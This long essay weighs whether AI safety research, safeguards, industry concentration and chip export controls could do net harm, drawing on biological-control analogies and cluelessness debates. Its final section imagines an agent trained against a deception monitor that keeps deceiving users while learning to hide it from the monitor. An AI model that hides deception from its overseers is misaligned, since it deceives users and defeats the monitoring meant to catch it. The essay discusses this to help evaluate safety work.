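Dai's list of hidden problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the risks that AI systems will be too bad at philosophy for people to rely on them in safety research, and that they will coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated.

Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through a visible problem and a separate 10% chance through a hidden one. The true risk is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), but the developer sees only 10%. It will release the system once the risk it sees is below 5%, so it waits. Safety researchers then cut the visible risk to 1%, and the developer releases the system at a true risk of 10.9% (1 − 0.99 × 0.9).

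Whether the researchers did harm depends on what would have happened without their fix, since the developer would eventually have released the system. Suppose that during a two-year wait other people would have cut the hidden risk to 4%, and somebody would then have fixed the visible problem. The developer would have released the system at a risk of about 5%, so the early fix added about 6 percentage points. If nobody would have made progress on the hidden problem, the later release would also have carried a risk of 10.9%, and the early fix only brought the danger forward.

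For the fix to do harm, the developer would also have to be willing to wait without it. If the developer would have released the system at 19% anyway, the same fix removes 8.1 points of risk. With these numbers, the fix does net harm only if the developer was more than about 58% likely to wait (8.1 ÷ 14.0, where 14.0 is the gap in points between releasing at 19% and waiting for 5%). Rivals would have to wait too, or one of them might release something just as dangerous.

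That looks optimistic. One commenter on Dai's post noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research in November 2026 and carried on. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky argues that many AI developers don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down. He works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, so he has a large financial stake in this view, but the xAI contract supports it.

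Dai replied to such objections by narrowing the claim to problems that would actually stop a release. The argument then holds, but it applies to much less safety work.

Another objection is that researchers may need to solve visible problems before they can solve hidden ones, which is roughly how Christiano defended RLHF. If the fix in the example also cut the hidden risk to 3%, the developer would release the system at about 4% risk, slightly lower than after the two-year wait. But another commenter thought work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

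Dai would rather people made hidden problems visible, and considers this almost as good as solving them. In the example, a developer that knew about both problems would still see a 10.9% risk after the fix, and would keep waiting. Dai also warns campaigners against basing their case for a pause on a single danger, such as a takeover by misaligned AI. If someone found a way to align AI, the public would see no reason to keep waiting, even if other dangers remained.

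Economic models don't settle whether safety progress encourages haste. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. Faster safety progress makes it easier for them to keep AI development to a safe pace, though it never rules out a race. But these firms respond to the true danger, and Dai is worried about dangers that developers can't see. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* explores how developers might use a safety breakthrough to build more powerful systems and so lose some of the safety they gained. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

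### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more sweeping argument. They imagine a rock climber who is bound to fall and who asks for chalk a few feet off the ground. The chalk will improve her grip, so she will fall from higher up and hurt herself more. The three philosophers think that safety measures may do the same for AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will certainly cause a disaster at some point, which they define as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
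2. On average, the first disaster will leave the world worse off if AI is more powerful when it happens.
3. Safety measures postpone that disaster, so AI will probably have become more powerful by then.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, people should not try to make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions. A sterile scalpel, for example, does not become more dangerous the longer surgeons use it.

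The first premise matters most, as another invented example shows. Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year, and a disaster does damage equal to the square of that power. If the chance of a disaster is 50% each year, the first one does 6 units of damage on average. A safety measure that cuts the yearly chance to 10% raises that average to 190, because the first disaster now comes after ten years on average instead of two.

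But this assumes that the danger never ends. If it ends after five years, perhaps because researchers find a lasting solution, the safety measure cuts the chance of any disaster from 97% to 41% and the expected damage of the first disaster from 4.4 units to 4.0. If the danger lasts a sixth year, the measure does harm again, raising the expected damage from 5.0 to 6.1. The case against safety measures therefore depends on how long AI will stay dangerous, which nobody knows.

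Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing every disaster requires great precision, which causing one does not. They add that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance.

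Another reply is that people can limit the damage when AI fails. The philosophers think such efforts would run into the same human limits and might also postpone the disaster. They concede that some measures could be worth having, such as ones that act like handholds for a falling climber.

The third reply is that later disasters matter too, not just the first. If a terrorist plans to bomb a village and is certain to bomb a town and a city afterwards, it is still worth saving the village, even though the first bomb to go off will then kill more people. The philosophers respond that, unlike these bombings, an AI catastrophe is not certain. That is reasonable, but it is in some tension with their first premise, because a disaster that kills 10,000 people is not certain either, though it is more likely than the end of humanity.

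Someone could instead defend the argument by saying that small early accidents are useful because they frighten people into acting. This works only if people learn from the accidents, and the xAI contract suggests that they don't always.

### Safety that only careful companies adopt

Some people who favour regulation worry that if no law requires a new safeguard, only careful companies will adopt it. Safeguards take time and computing power, so these companies would fall behind reckless ones. The reckless companies' lead would then keep growing, because better models attract more investment and help to build their successors.

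A safeguard can work and still raise the overall risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to lead when AI becomes dangerous, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one leads and 20% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 12.5%. A new safeguard cuts the careful company's risk to 3% but slows it down, so its chance of leading falls to 35%. The overall risk rises to about 14%. The safeguard would have reduced the overall risk if the careful company's chance of leading had stayed above 44%.

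Companies have adopted safeguards unevenly. A 2026 forum post, *Have we already lost*, reports that OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety policies were much less strict than Anthropic's original one. Many companies' policies don't mention withdrawing a model, and according to the post, it is plausible that xAI has already broken its own policy.

Yet by late 2026 Anthropic, which had presented itself as the careful company, had taken the lead. This is a serious objection to the claim that careful companies fall behind. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a well-chosen safeguard can bring large benefits with very little downside. He hopes companies like Anthropic will develop such safeguards and rivals will copy them. In the example, a safeguard that did not slow the careful company would cut the overall risk to 11.5%, even if the reckless company ignored it.

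Anthropic is only one company, though, and it dropped its promise to pause before it took the lead. Its success shows that a company can lead while keeping safeguards that burden it little, but doesn't show that it could do so with more burdensome ones.

A careful company that falls behind may also stop being careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player game in which unsafe development was faster. Players chose it more often when behind than when ahead. This fits how companies explain their own haste, though people playing a game may behave differently from executives.

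One remedy is to help the careful company keep up, for example by subsidising its computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that this often improves safety if the company is much more careful than its rivals, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more careful. Anyone backing a company for its safety record therefore needs to know how much more careful it is than its rivals.

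### Losing control or concentrating power

People who fear losing control of AI often want only a few companies to develop it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours in 2025: two companies can agree to slow down more easily than ten can, and a regulator can watch them more closely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives this some support, citing a model of competition in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

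But if those few developers keep AI under control, they will hold an extremely powerful technology, and Toner notes that small groups with great power have a bad record. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours how the executives of one company could come to dominate the United States and then the world. Spreading AI widely reduces that danger but makes it harder to stop someone from building AI that can't be controlled.

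The better choice depends on how likely each outcome is, and well-informed people disagree widely about that. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed both Toner and Karnofsky, said that estimates of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control range from one in 1,000 to one in two. Suppose a policy would halve that chance but add 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. By the highest estimate, the policy would remove 25 points of risk, five times as much as it adds, but by the lowest it would remove only 0.05 points, a hundredth of what it adds.

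Technical research can also shift the balance of power. Karnofsky and Wiblin discussed how a method that makes AI obey its owners could help a small group seize power. Karnofsky also thinks almost any policy either centralises or decentralises power, and so has a substantial chance of doing harm. He doesn't think giving a government powers to use only if it needs them avoids the problem, since nobody knows who will hold those powers later.

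Some work reduces both dangers. A method for finding hidden goals in a model could reveal a goal that emerged by accident in training or a secret loyalty that someone planted. Toner also favours making companies disclose more and hiring more technical experts into government, neither of which requires deciding first which danger is greater.

Rules that slow AI down can backfire even without concentrating power. For example, a rule that cuts risk from 2% to 1% a month but extends the dangerous period from one year to three raises the total risk from about 22% to about 30%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds this effect in a model of a limit on risk. Slowing down helps most when researchers use the extra time well. When safety research was only a quarter as productive as the model's standard estimate, the limit raised the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points,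 though the comparison depended on how the model scaled the dangers.

Campaigning for a policy can also create opponents. Karnofsky contrasts AI with global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, he says, whatever one group wants, another is usually working for the opposite, so it is easy to turn people against a cause. He says he has heard many stories of good safety researchers who badly annoyed someone important. These are only anecdotes, and the same argument may annoy some officials and persuade others.

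### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Toner's research centre in Washington did some of the early analysis behind these controls. She told 80,000 Hours that the case for restricting the machines is strong, because a single Dutch company makes the most advanced ones and China can't easily replace them. The controls on chips, which began in October 2022, are more disputed.

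Critics say US export controls on chips help the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy at home, which helps fund improvements at Huawei and SMIC. In 2025 China stopped its companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the US was considering allowing. This is consistent with the critics' view, since a government that wants to build up its own chipmakers might welcome less foreign competition. But Toner thought it might equally have been a bargaining tactic.

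Supporters answer that China would have built up its chip industry anyway. Its government had expected American restrictions since at least 2015 and was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the industry, with disappointing results. Some of Huawei's apparent progress was also misleading. According to Toner, Huawei used a front company to get TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, to make a large stock of advanced parts.

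The gap between the two countries' AI models doesn't settle the matter. Toner put China two to three years behind in 2023 and six to twelve months behind in September 2025, but the gap might have closed even faster without the controls. A better question is how many advanced chips China makes compared with how many it would have made without the controls, but Toner had not seen a good answer.

American officials have also changed their stated reasons for the controls. They first cited China's military and the government's human rights abuses, and later China's ability to build very advanced AI. By 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was defining success as a larger American share of the chip market, a measure by which the controls do harm whenever they block a sale.

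Even if the controls slow China down, they may concentrate power. If nearly all the world's AI computing power is in the United States, other countries, including American allies, become vulnerable to pressure from the US government. Toner thought this was probably right, but said she had not considered it much.

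## Judging the likely sign of an AI safety project

Training methods, safety companies and chip controls have little in common with insects, so before using the biological record to judge them, we have to ask whether its rate of harm applies to them. Roughly 0.5–2.5% of the insect species that people released did net harm, and the rate is probably lower for those that passed modern screening. If AI safety projects did net harm that rarely, their critics would have little reason for concern.

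### Does the biological rate carry over?

A past rate is a good guide only to new cases that resemble the old ones. The harmful releases tended to share four features: the animal ate many things, nobody had tested for the harm it went on to do, it spread without help, and it did little to its target. Each feature has a rough equivalent in AI. For example, a project has broad effects if people can use its results for many things besides safety, and it spreads by itself if others can copy it without its creators' help.

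The table gives one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "partly", with three biological cases for comparison.

| Case | Broad effects | Side effects untested | Spreads by itself | Weak against its target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vedalia beetle | No | Partly | Yes | No | 1.5 |
| Thistle weevil | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | 2 |
| Cane toad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Safety benchmarks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | 2.5 |
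| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | 2.5 |
| RLHF | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 3 |
| Interpretability research | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3 |
| Published warnings | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 3 |
| Companies founded for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 3.5 |

These scores are rough judgements. RLHF gets a "partly" for testing because its developers measured how it changed a model's answers, but not how a popular chatbot would affect investment in AI. For the AI cases, "partly" in the "weak against its target" column mostly means that well-informed people disagree.

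All six AI cases score higher than the thistle weevil, which badly damaged a native plant, so the average rate for insects is probably too low for these cases. But they are in the table because critics had already accused them of backfiring, so they are weak evidence about ordinary projects. A team that tests one company's model for knowledge of biological weapons, and reports only to that company, would score much lower.

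### What biologists could observe

Biologists can study a natural enemy where it already lives before releasing it somewhere new. Before judging the beetle that Florida released against tropical soda apple, for example, they could check whether it fed on aubergine crops in South America. A new alignment method isn't already in use anywhere that researchers can observe it. They can test it on smaller and older models, but the results can mislead, since a method such as debate may work only on much larger ones.

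Unlike balsamroot, which could not prepare for the gall flies, people can read research and react to it. OpenAI's founders reacted to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and China's government reacted to the chip controls. Reactions can also reduce harm, as when people filter a text out of a model's training data. These reactions make the outcome harder to forecast, but they don't always make it worse.

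There are also only six AI cases, whereas Hinz and colleagues counted 457 weed agents. The six involve many of the same people and companies. Even if they were independent and had all turned out well, that would prove little, because with a true harm rate of 39%, six projects would still all avoid harm about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Finally, people working on AI have not agreed on which outcome to measure, whereas an ecologist can count thistles. Someone who fears an AI takeover would see a month's delay in AI development as a gain, but someone waiting for a new medicine would see it as a loss.

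For a broad project that anyone can copy, the chance of net harm is probably well above 2.5%, but we can't use the biological record to estimate how far above. A more useful question is how much harm a project could risk at different odds.

### Break-even calculations

The rule for judging whether biological control was worthwhile overall also works for a single project. Leaving aside what it costs to run, a project is worth doing when *p* × *B* > *q* × *H*, where *p* and *q* are its chances of doing good and harm, and *B* and *H* are the sizes of the benefit and the harm. It breaks even when the harm is *p*/*q* times the benefit.

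| Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | The project breaks even if the harm is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 100 times the benefit |
| 10% | 4% | 2.5 times the benefit |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 times the benefit |
| 55% | 45% | 1.2 times the benefit |

At the odds in the top row, a project should go ahead unless the possible harm is enormous. At 55% to 45%, it is a bad idea if the harm is only a little larger than the benefit. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI research to within 20%, so the rule is unreliable at those odds.

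A large chance of having no effect doesn't change this limit. A project with a 3% chance of helping and a 2% chance of doing harm has the same limit as one with chances of 60% and 40%, because the limit depends only on the ratio between the two chances. But the first project has less to gain or lose on average, so its cost is more likely to exceed what it achieves.

As with biological control, a few extreme outcomes can dominate *B* and *H*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argue that people who try to do as much good as possible count on finding a few extreme successes but neglect extreme harms. A charitable project's effect is often the product of many factors, so a few projects tend to have enormous effects, some of which could be bad. For example, a mediocre team that takes on an important problem may discourage a better team from trying, and the loss could be as large as the better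 team's success would have been.

If 99 projects each do one unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, the projects together do net harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that stopping someone else's disastrous project can be one of the best things a person can do. That is true if somebody can recognise the disaster in time and has the power to stop it. Froggatt recognised the danger of the cane toad but could not stop its release.

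We can express the break-even point for capability spillover in days. Suppose that each extra month to prepare for powerful AI lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that a safety project lowers it by 0.01 points. The project breaks even if it brings powerful AI forward by a tenth of a month, or three days. A 10% chance of bringing it forward by a month would, on average, cancel the same benefit. If each extra month lowers the risk by only 0.02 points, the break-even point rises to 15 days.

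The same calculation can be applied to the argument over RLHF. At a loss of 0.1 points a month, the few days that Christiano estimated for his early work would come to about 0.01 points, and the four to eight weeks implied by Habryka's estimate would come to 0.09–0.18 points. So they could agree on how much safer RLHF made AI and still disagree about whether it did net harm.

### Are the odds close to even?

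Holden Karnofsky thinks the odds that work on AI will do more good than harm are barely better than even. When Rob Wiblin asked him on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether a well-defined project was more like 60/40 or 51/49, he said he tended to think it was "worse than 51/49". For example, a promising alignment method might lead people to abandon another method that would have worked. Wiblin suggested that even protecting models from sabotage might backfire, if the fear of sabotage is what keeps the United States and China from racing. Karnofsky agreed this was possible, but thought frightened countries might equally race despite the risk.

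He works in AI safety anyway because he thinks its potential impact is high. If a project could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, odds of 50.5 to 49.5 in its favor would still give an average gain of 0.01 points, which might be worth a great deal. This assumes the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit. If the harm were 2% larger, the gain would disappear.

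Wiblin was more optimistic about the next 20 to 50 years, putting work such as interpretability and security at about 60/40, although he thought most of it would probably make no difference. Karnofsky agreed that the odds are better for narrower goals, but said that most people who go into AI hope to influence the very long run.

Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, very tentatively estimates a roughly 60% chance that the field as a whole has done more good than harm so far. Some of the dangers on the list have little to do with speeding up AI. Trying to control AI systems might turn them into enemies, and if they have interests that matter morally, controlling them could be a serious harm. The field may also lose some integrity as it grows and becomes more professional. Schmied's estimate is weak evidence about any single project, because the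 effects of a few companies could outweigh those of hundreds of papers.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. If you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, which may change which children they conceive, and one of those children may become a dictator. Such effects don't fade or cancel out. If each of *n* unforeseen effects is equally likely to do one unit of good or harm, the size of their total tends to grow with √*n*, so 10,000 of them typically add up to around 100 units of net good or harm. But leaving the woman alone is just as likely to produce a dictator, so these effects give you no reason to choose either action. This is simple cluelessness, and Greaves thinks we can safely ignore it.

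Cluelessness is complex when there are real arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments about whether that is good or bad. Much AI safety work is like this. There is evidence that RLHF made models more honest and evidence that it drew money into AI, and we can't assume the two effects are equal.

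Greaves suggests that a rational person in this position might hold a range of probabilities, some favouring one action and some the other. On one reading, either action is then permissible. She is tentative about this and accepts that people may have to settle on their own probabilities and act on them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

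In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues for a more drastic conclusion, that if we care equally about everyone and count every consequence, we have no justification for preferring any action to any other. He argues that we could justify a preference only if we expected an ideally rational version of ourselves to judge that action's total consequences to be better. He thinks our picture of those consequences is too coarse for that, partly because no one has thought of some of them.

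Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 40–60% chance of helping and otherwise does harm, and that the harm could be anywhere from half to twice the benefit. If the benefit is 1, the average net effect is between −0.8 (0.4 − 0.6 × 2) and +0.4 (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5). DiGiovanni would call it arbitrary to pick any single number in that range, including the middle one. He would trust people's intuitions if they understood the mechanisms deeply and had a record of success in similar cases, but he thinks they have neither when they try to improve the whole future.

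*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that a competition for critiques of this argument drew 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld the largest prize because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats the problem as a lack of time to think through facts we already have. If that is right, we could estimate how much we are missing. This account fits the cane toad well, since Froggatt worked out much of the danger from what was already known, but it doesn't fit the insect that New Zealand released against broom, which was carrying a bacterium unknown to science.

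Graham (2025), in *If wild animal welfare is intractable, everything is intractable*, replies that doubts this strong would count against every cause. People often say that ecosystems are too complicated to help wild animals safely. Graham's example is patterned glass that stops birds flying into windows. These collisions may kill more than a billion birds a year in North America. A bird that survives will probably live another year or two, eat many insects and then die of something else, so the net effect on animals is unclear. But AI policy and global health programmes also affect wild animals by changing how people use land, and hardly anyone rejects them for that reason.

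Graham is right to ask for one standard, but this doesn't tell us which one to use, and Graham doubts all the usual ones. Counting only the people or animals we meant to help is arbitrary. Giving every effect a precise probability leads to views that reverse whenever new evidence comes in, and a movement can't support a policy one month and oppose it the next.

DiGiovanni may well be right about an action's total consequences for all time. A funder can still ask a narrower question, such as whether a project is likely to raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe in the next twenty years. Regulators do much the same when they ask whether a beetle will eat native plants. The choice of question is partly arbitrary too, but the funder can state it openly and others can challenge it.

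### A screening procedure

For questions of that size, AI safety teams could adapt the host-range tests that biologists use for weed insects.

A safety team could start with what its project is most likely to affect and work outwards, as testers of a biological control agent start with the target weed's closest relatives. For a new training method, the team would first consider the model's capabilities, then the developer's decision about when to release it, rivals' responses, and the effect on laws and the balance of power. The team doesn't have to trace every consequence, and the conservation record suggests looking first for direct effects and simple chains.

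The team should first test the most direct effects by comparing the capabilities of copies of the model with and without the safety method. A stricter test is to have a few good engineers spend two weeks using the method to make the model as capable as possible. If they make no progress, rivals probably won't find the method very useful either. The team should decide beforehand how large a gain in capabilities would stop the release, or it will be tempted to explain away the result.

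Publication can't be undone, so it should come last. The team can try the method in-house, then share it with a few groups that work only on reducing risk, and publish if their results are good. Waiting to publish slows down other safety researchers, and the method may leak anyway.

Staff at Wild Animal Initiative, a research nonprofit, recommend building monitoring into projects from the start and designing them to be reversible. Funders should pay for the monitoring before the release, because biologists have found it harder to raise money afterwards. Monitoring an AI method would require tracking which developers use it and whether they use it to build more capable models.

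The team also has to consider the harm from refusing or delaying, which for Hawaii's wiliwili trees could have been extinction. Suppose a method would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 points if released today, but loses a tenth of that value each month as models change. Three more months of testing would shrink the reduction by 0.006 points, so the tests are worth running only if they are likely to prevent more harm than that.

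Even a careful team would miss some long chains of events. Probably no test in 2010 would have predicted that founding DeepMind would lead others to found OpenAI, and then Anthropic.

### Why a team shouldn't decide alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises even when everyone involved means well. Suppose several groups could each take the same action, and each estimates its value with some random error. If every group that gets a positive estimate goes ahead, the most optimistic group effectively decides for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse. For a harmful action, the chance that at least one of *N* groups goes ahead is

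1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Here *V* is the true value of the action, which is negative, and *F*(−*V*) is the chance that any one group correctly judges it harmful. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the groups' errors, a single group gets it wrong 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is about 50% with four groups, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

One of their examples is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859. Publishing a dangerous AI method is similar, because a single research group can do it.

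Each group can protect against the curse by being more cautious. In one version of the model with four groups, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The groups can also vote. A majority of five would wrongly approve the harmful action 3% of the time, whereas at least one of the five would take it 58% of the time if each decided alone. Groups can also agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference the next year settled on guidelines.

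A veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of five reviewers can block a project, at least one will block a good project 58% of the time, assuming it would do as much good as the other action did harm. A majority vote is therefore better than requiring everyone to agree.

The calculations also assume that the groups make independent errors. Many AI safety researchers read the same forums and have worked at the same few companies, so a vote among them would correct fewer mistakes than calculated. A review panel should include people from outside the field.

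*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often been right. One example is Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity. The cane toad case also supports the objection, because a vote would have gone heavily against Froggatt.

A commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Reviewers could follow this advice by writing down their own estimates before hearing anyone else's, and by answering the strongest objection with evidence instead of calling the objector biased as Froggatt's critics did.

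### An invented project

Suppose a nonprofit develops a monitor that reads an AI agent's working notes and raises an alarm when the agent seems about to deceive its user. The most immediate risk is that developers will train their agents by penalising them for setting off the alarm.

The team tries this on a small model. The trained copy completes 46% of long tasks, compared with 40% for an untrained copy, so there is some capability spillover. The alarms almost stop, but people who read the full records find that the agent still deceives its user in 12% of tasks, down from 20%. Training on the monitor has made the agent somewhat more honest, but has also taught it to hide the deception that remains. Using the monitor only to watch the agent does not affect its capabilities.

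The team estimates that publishing the monitor would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 points. But developers would train on it, and powerful AI would arrive nine days sooner. Each month sooner adds 0.1 points of risk, so nine days would add 0.03 points, and publication would do net harm. The team could instead license the monitor to three developers that promise not to train on it. The benefit would fall to 0.015 points, but powerful AI would arrive only one day sooner, adding about 0.003 points of risk. Overall, licensing would cut the risk by about 0.012 points.

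The team also sees a 2% chance that a developer will trust the monitor too much and release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back, which would add 0.5 points of risk. On average, this adds 0.01 points of risk and cancels most of the gain. The team therefore pays outside auditors to look for deception that the monitor misses, which it expects to halve this added risk. The net gain is then about 0.007 points (0.015 − 0.003 − 0.005).

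Five outside reviewers estimate the licensing plan's effect at −4, −1, 3, 5 and 8 thousandths of a point. The middle estimate is 3, less than half the team's 7. Such gaps are common because the people who propose a project are usually optimistic about it. Three of the five reviewers still expect the plan to do good, so the team goes ahead with it and does not publish.

The result depends heavily on the value of a month's delay, which nobody has measured. If a month is worth 0.3 points instead of 0.1, the lost day subtracts 0.01 points and the plan breaks even. DiGiovanni could fairly say that choosing 0.1 over 0.3 is arbitrary. But the reviewers now know which assumption to argue about, and the auditors know what to look for. If the auditors catch a developer training on the monitor, the team can end the licence and stop sending updates, although the developer will probably keep the copy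 it has.
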